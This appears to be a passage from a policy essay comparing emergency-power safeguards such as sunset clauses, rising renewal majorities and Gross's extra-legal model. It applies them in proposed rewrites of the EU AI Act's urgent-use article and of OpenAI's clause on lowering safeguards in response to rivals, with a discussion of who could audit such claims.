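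Berman (2013) argued in *The Paradox of Counterterrorism Sunset Provisions* that expiry dates can make matters worse, because legislators who are uneasy about a harsh law pass it on the grounds that it is temporary, then fail to correct it when the date arrives.

The case for expiry dates rests partly on what has happened without them. Congress authorised military force in 2001 against those behind the 11 September attacks, and in 2002 against Iraq. Neither authorisation had an end date, and Congress did not repeal the second until December 2025. Lauenroth (2025), in *Sunset Provisions in National Security Legislation*, argued that expiry dates would almost certainly have narrowed the first and removed the potential for abuse of the second.

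Lauenroth also credited expiry dates with improving debate on Section 702, a surveillance power that Congress must periodically renew. The deadline made Congress reconsider the law in 2024, when it restricted the FBI's searches of the collected data but widened the range of companies that must help collect it.

Canada's experience is more encouraging. According to Prospect's *Coronavirus and parliament*, certain investigative powers in Canada's 2001 terrorism law were due to expire in early 2007. The House of Commons voted against extending them, and they lapsed that year. According to a transcript on openparliament.ca, a witness later told a parliamentary committee that terrorism prosecutions had continued without them.

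The Conservative government wanted to keep these powers in 2007 but held only a minority of seats, so it could not renew them alone. Parliament brought them back in 2013, after the Conservatives had won a majority. This suggests that an expiry date works best when the party seeking renewal does not control the vote, though two votes in one country are weak evidence.

### Approval that gets harder with each renewal

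Ackerman's proposal would produce that situation deliberately. The executive could act alone for one week, or two if the legislature were not in session. A simple majority could then approve the emergency for two or three months. The next two months would require 60% of the votes, the two after that 70%, and every later renewal 80%.

Suppose a government holds 55 of 100 seats. It can win the first vote alone, but needs 5 opposition votes to win the second, 15 for the third and 25 for the fourth. Ackerman expected this to make the executive more careful from the start, because it would soon need its opponents' support. Legislators who had backed the emergency at first could also vote to end it later without looking weak on terrorism.

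Ackerman preferred requiring a larger legislative majority for each extension to setting a fixed final date. Poland's constitution allows an emergency of 90 days and one extension of 60, after which the emergency must end even if the danger continues. Ackerman thought that a government still facing a real danger on day 151 would be tempted to break the law. Rising majorities avoid that problem when nearly everyone sees the danger, but they also let a minority of legislators end a measure that most still consider necessary.

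South Africa's constitution requires 60% of the National Assembly to extend a state of emergency beyond the first few months. Ackerman praised this rule but noted that the African National Congress then held 266 of the 400 seats, or 66.5%, so it could have renewed an emergency indefinitely without any other party's votes.

The COVID-19 pandemic also showed that a government can avoid the 60% threshold by using an ordinary statute. By 2020 the party had 230 seats, ten short of the threshold. But on 15 March 2020 the government declared a state of disaster under a statute that lets a minister extend the declaration by a month at a time without a vote. Daily Maverick's *COVID LOCKDOWN* (2022) reported that the government extended it again two years later.

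The Democratic Alliance, then in opposition, argued that Parliament should be able to end such measures. The Constitutional Court of South Africa dismissed the challenge in *Democratic Alliance v Minister of Co-operative Governance and Traditional Affairs and Others* (2026). Earlier in the case, the High Court had relied on a reasonable legal distinction, which is that a state of emergency, unlike a state of disaster, permits departures from constitutional rights. Even so, the strict voting rule did not apply to the country's longest recent period of emergency restrictions. Drafters therefore need to check which other powers would allow the same conduct with less scrutiny.

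### Minimum protections, publication and repair

Some protections should stay in force no matter what anyone approves, as some rights do under the human-rights treaties. A fixed minimum is quick to apply because nobody has to weigh it during a crisis. But drafters have to choose it in advance, and they may choose badly. Officials may also come to treat everything above the minimum as optional.

Publishing every use of the clause lets outsiders notice when exceptions become routine. Ackerman rejected complete openness because terrorists also read the news, but he pointed out that much sensitive information is useless to them within a week or so. A short delay would protect many operations. For the rest, Ackerman would give opposition parties a majority on the oversight committees, with immediate access to all documents and the power to decide what to release. He also saw that requiring a larger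 majority for each renewal could tempt governments to hide their mistakes, so a clause with this requirement needs stronger disclosure rules.

The last safeguard is a duty to undo the action if approval is refused, which discourages people from acting first in the hope that nobody will reverse the result. But some actions cannot be undone, such as detaining someone overnight or releasing model weights that thousands of people then download. Ackerman proposed full compensation for innocent people detained in an emergency, which at least makes the state pay for part of the harm. A clause can also forbid irreversible steps until approval arrives. Both rules may make officials hesitate when they should act.

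### The case for no clause at all

The legal scholar Oren Gross argued in *Chaos and Rules* (2003) that officials facing a grave danger may sometimes have to break the law, and that the law should not be changed to allow this. Emergency clauses rest on the assumption that people can keep emergencies separate from normal life. Gross thought this assumption was false because emergency government had become normal.

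Under the "Extra-Legal Measures model", an official may break the law if they believe it is necessary to protect the public, but must openly admit it. The public then decides, directly or through its representatives, whether to approve the act or hold the official responsible. Whatever it decides, the law still applies in later cases. Gross wanted officials' uncertainty about the public's decision to discourage them from breaking the law.

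Abraham Lincoln's conduct in 1861 is a partial example. He suspended the right to challenge detention in court without asking Congress, defended the decision to Congress that July, and received its authorisation in 1863. The example is only partial because he also argued that the suspension was lawful.

One objection is that the risk of punishment would stop officials from acting except in extraordinary circumstances. *Extra-legality and the ethic of political responsibility*, a later essay on the model, replies that this restraint is "the point".

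Ackerman's objection is harder to answer. After an attack, the people judging the official are frightened too, and officials who have presented breaking the law as a virtue have a reason to keep them frightened. The model also relies on officials to admit what they did, though admitting it exposes them to a judgement they could avoid by keeping the act secret. Gross could fairly reply that people abuse emergency clauses too, and that a clause makes the abuse legal.

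Gross's model works for AI rules only if someone can impose a real penalty. The EU AI Act lets each member state decide how far its public authorities can be fined, so in some countries a police force might risk very little. Gross was also writing mainly about violent crises, where there may be no time to consult anyone. A flood can leave just as little time, so civil protection authorities have a good case for a lawful way to act before consulting anyone.

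OpenAI has a weaker case for such a clause, because a rival's release rarely requires it to lower its own safeguards within hours. Deleting its clause on rivals is a serious alternative to improving it, because OpenAI would then have to break or rewrite its framework in public to follow a careless competitor. But deletion alone would still let OpenAI consider rivals in its ordinary judgements about safeguards.

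### Article 46 rewritten

The urgent procedure in Article 46 lets police and civil protection authorities start using an unassessed system and ask the regulator for permission afterwards. The version below keeps that power but limits it.

| New wording | Loophole it closes | Cost in speed |
|---|---|---|
| An authority may act first only if a person's life or safety is in imminent danger and waiting for an answer would add to the danger. | Police can now cite public security without an imminent danger to anyone. | None in a rescue; other uses must wait for permission. |
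| It must notify the regulator when it starts and send a full request within 24 hours. | "Without undue delay" has no limit in hours. | A few minutes at the start, then staff time. |
| Permission ends after 72 hours unless the regulator has approved the use. | Use can continue for as long as the regulator fails to answer. | The system may go off during the emergency. |
| Approval lasts at most 30 days. The regulator may renew it once; a second renewal also needs the Commission's consent, and any later one the consent of two-thirds of member states. | There is no maximum period or rule on renewal. | None at first; growing delays in a long emergency. |
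| A new approval for the same or a similar system within a year counts as a renewal. | A regulator could issue fresh approvals each season, as with pesticides. | Some delay when a second, unrelated emergency occurs. |
| A trained person must check each output before anyone acts on it, and nobody may use a system that has failed its assessment. | Nobody has to confirm any protection before the regulator decides. | Seconds or minutes for each decision. |
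| The regulator must publish every use within 30 days, including refusals. It may withhold operational details for six months. | Repeated refused uses can go unreported. | None. |
| If permission ends without approval, or the regulator withdraws it, the authority must stop, seal the outputs, review decisions based on them and compensate people wrongly harmed. | Discarding outputs leaves their effects in place, and the present duty does not clearly cover withdrawals. | None directly, though officials may hesitate. |

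Sealing the outputs preserves evidence for complaints and court cases, which deletion could destroy.

In the earlier example of a flood on 10 January 2028, the regulator took 14 days to approve the system. Under the new wording, the authority would have to switch it off on 13 January and could not use it again until 24 January. If the water was still high, people could die during those 11 days without the system. This is the most dangerous change in the table, and a country should adopt it only if its regulator has staff on call.

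If the regulator approved the system on 13 January, the approval would expire by 12 February. The authority would then have to explain why it still needed an unassessed system. Without a renewal, the system would run for 33 days instead of 94.

### OpenAI's clause on rivals rewritten

The OpenAI text allows the company to adjust safeguards "accordingly" and lets it decide at every step. A stricter version could require approval before any adjustment, because the company would not be responding to a sudden disaster such as a flood.

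| New wording | Loophole it closes | Cost in speed |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI may lower a safeguard against malicious users if another developer has released a High model in the same area without comparable safeguards. | The present clause also covers unreleased models, which outsiders can rarely check. | OpenAI must wait until the rival's release. |
| Two outside assessors, whom OpenAI does not choose, must first confirm this with their own tests. They must also agree that the change would not meaningfully raise the overall risk, allowing for how other developers may respond. | OpenAI confirms its own trigger and assesses the risk itself. | Probably several weeks. |
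| OpenAI must publish the plan and the assessors' reasons 14 days before the change. | The public acknowledgement has no deadline. | Two weeks. |
| The change ends after 90 days, or 7 days after the rival fixes the problem. Each renewal needs the agreement of one more assessor. | The clause has no end date. | More time for each renewal. |
| OpenAI may not use the clause for Critical models, for monitoring and containing its own models, or to release weights. Its models must stay within a fixed limit on dangerous answers. | Being slightly safer than the rival is enough, even as standards fall. | Some changes become impossible. |
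| If a condition fails, OpenAI must restore the safeguard within 48 hours and investigate misuse in the meantime. | Nothing expressly requires OpenAI to restore a safeguard. | None before the change. |
| OpenAI may not use a rival's weak safeguards to justify weaker ones in any other decision. Amendments to this clause take six months to apply. | OpenAI can consider rivals in its ordinary judgement or rewrite the clause at once. | Six months for an amendment. |

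Renewals should require more assessors rather than a larger majority of OpenAI's board, because directors who usually vote together would reach a higher threshold as easily as a lower one. South Africa's rule requiring a larger majority had this weakness when one party held two-thirds of the seats in parliament.

OpenAI could object most strongly to the exclusion of Critical models. If a rival sold a model without safeguards that could attack well-defended systems, companies under attack might quickly need an equally capable tool. But OpenAI could give that tool to known defenders, as it planned to do with Astra's advanced functions, while keeping the public restrictions.

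OpenAI could also delete the six-month delay along with everything else. This is harder to prevent, because it requires a commitment that OpenAI cannot change alone. A contract with the assessors might work, as might a court order if California wins or settles its suit. OpenAI is already rewriting the framework, according to Axios, so it could change the clause now, but a rewrite alone would not fully bind it.

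### Who could check a company's claim about a rival

A regulator has the strongest legal position. The EU's AI Office can demand documents from providers of general-purpose models and evaluate the models, so it could examine both OpenAI and the rival. But its powers depend on EU law, and it might take months to decide. California's Attorney General can investigate and sue, but has no laboratory to test models.

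Government safety institutes, such as the UK's AI Security Institute, have more of the technical skill, and they have tested models from several developers, which helps them compare. But their access largely depends on the companies' cooperation, and a company might withdraw access if an institute publicly singled it out as careless. A government may also be reluctant to criticise a domestic company it sees as part of a race with another country.

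Independent auditors are closest to doing this work already. OpenAI's framework calls for outside tests only if the company thinks a release warrants them. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* went further and announced a pilot in which Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire examine the alignment, safeguards and monitoring of the company's models. The pilot includes on-site access, a process for resolving disputes, and disclosure of conflicts of interest. But these groups are assessing OpenAI at its invitation, and they cannot learn from that access how well rivals protect their own models.

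An independent board, like Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, can refuse approval but would need others to run the tests. The most workable arrangement is probably for auditors to test both models, with a regulator choosing the auditors and hearing disputes. Where no regulator has that power, an independent board could choose the auditors if the company cannot dismiss board members for refusing approval.

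The assessors would need four kinds of information about the rival:

- how capable its model is in the dangerous area, measured with the same tests as OpenAI's;
- how often it gives dangerous help, including after determined attempts to trick it;
- who can use it, and whether the rival monitors and bans dangerous users;
- whether the rival plans to fix the weakness soon.

Assessors can learn much of the first two by using a released model, if the rival does not block their accounts. Monitoring is harder to see from outside, because a model that answers a dangerous question may look unprotected even if the rival later reports the user to the police. The assessors would have to ask the rival, which may refuse to help a competitor lower its safeguards. If they cannot get enough evidence, they should answer no. A confidential process would also avoid direct exchanges of plans between competitors,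 which could cause problems under competition law.

Published figures are a poor substitute for joint tests. Pachocki's proposed limits on training, for example, rely on perplexity. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, pointed out that Anthropic's models split text into more pieces per word than OpenAI's, which lowers their perplexity per piece, so a simple comparison would make them look closer to a limit than they are. An assessor who compared two companies' published refusal rates could make a similar mistake if one company had used easier questions.
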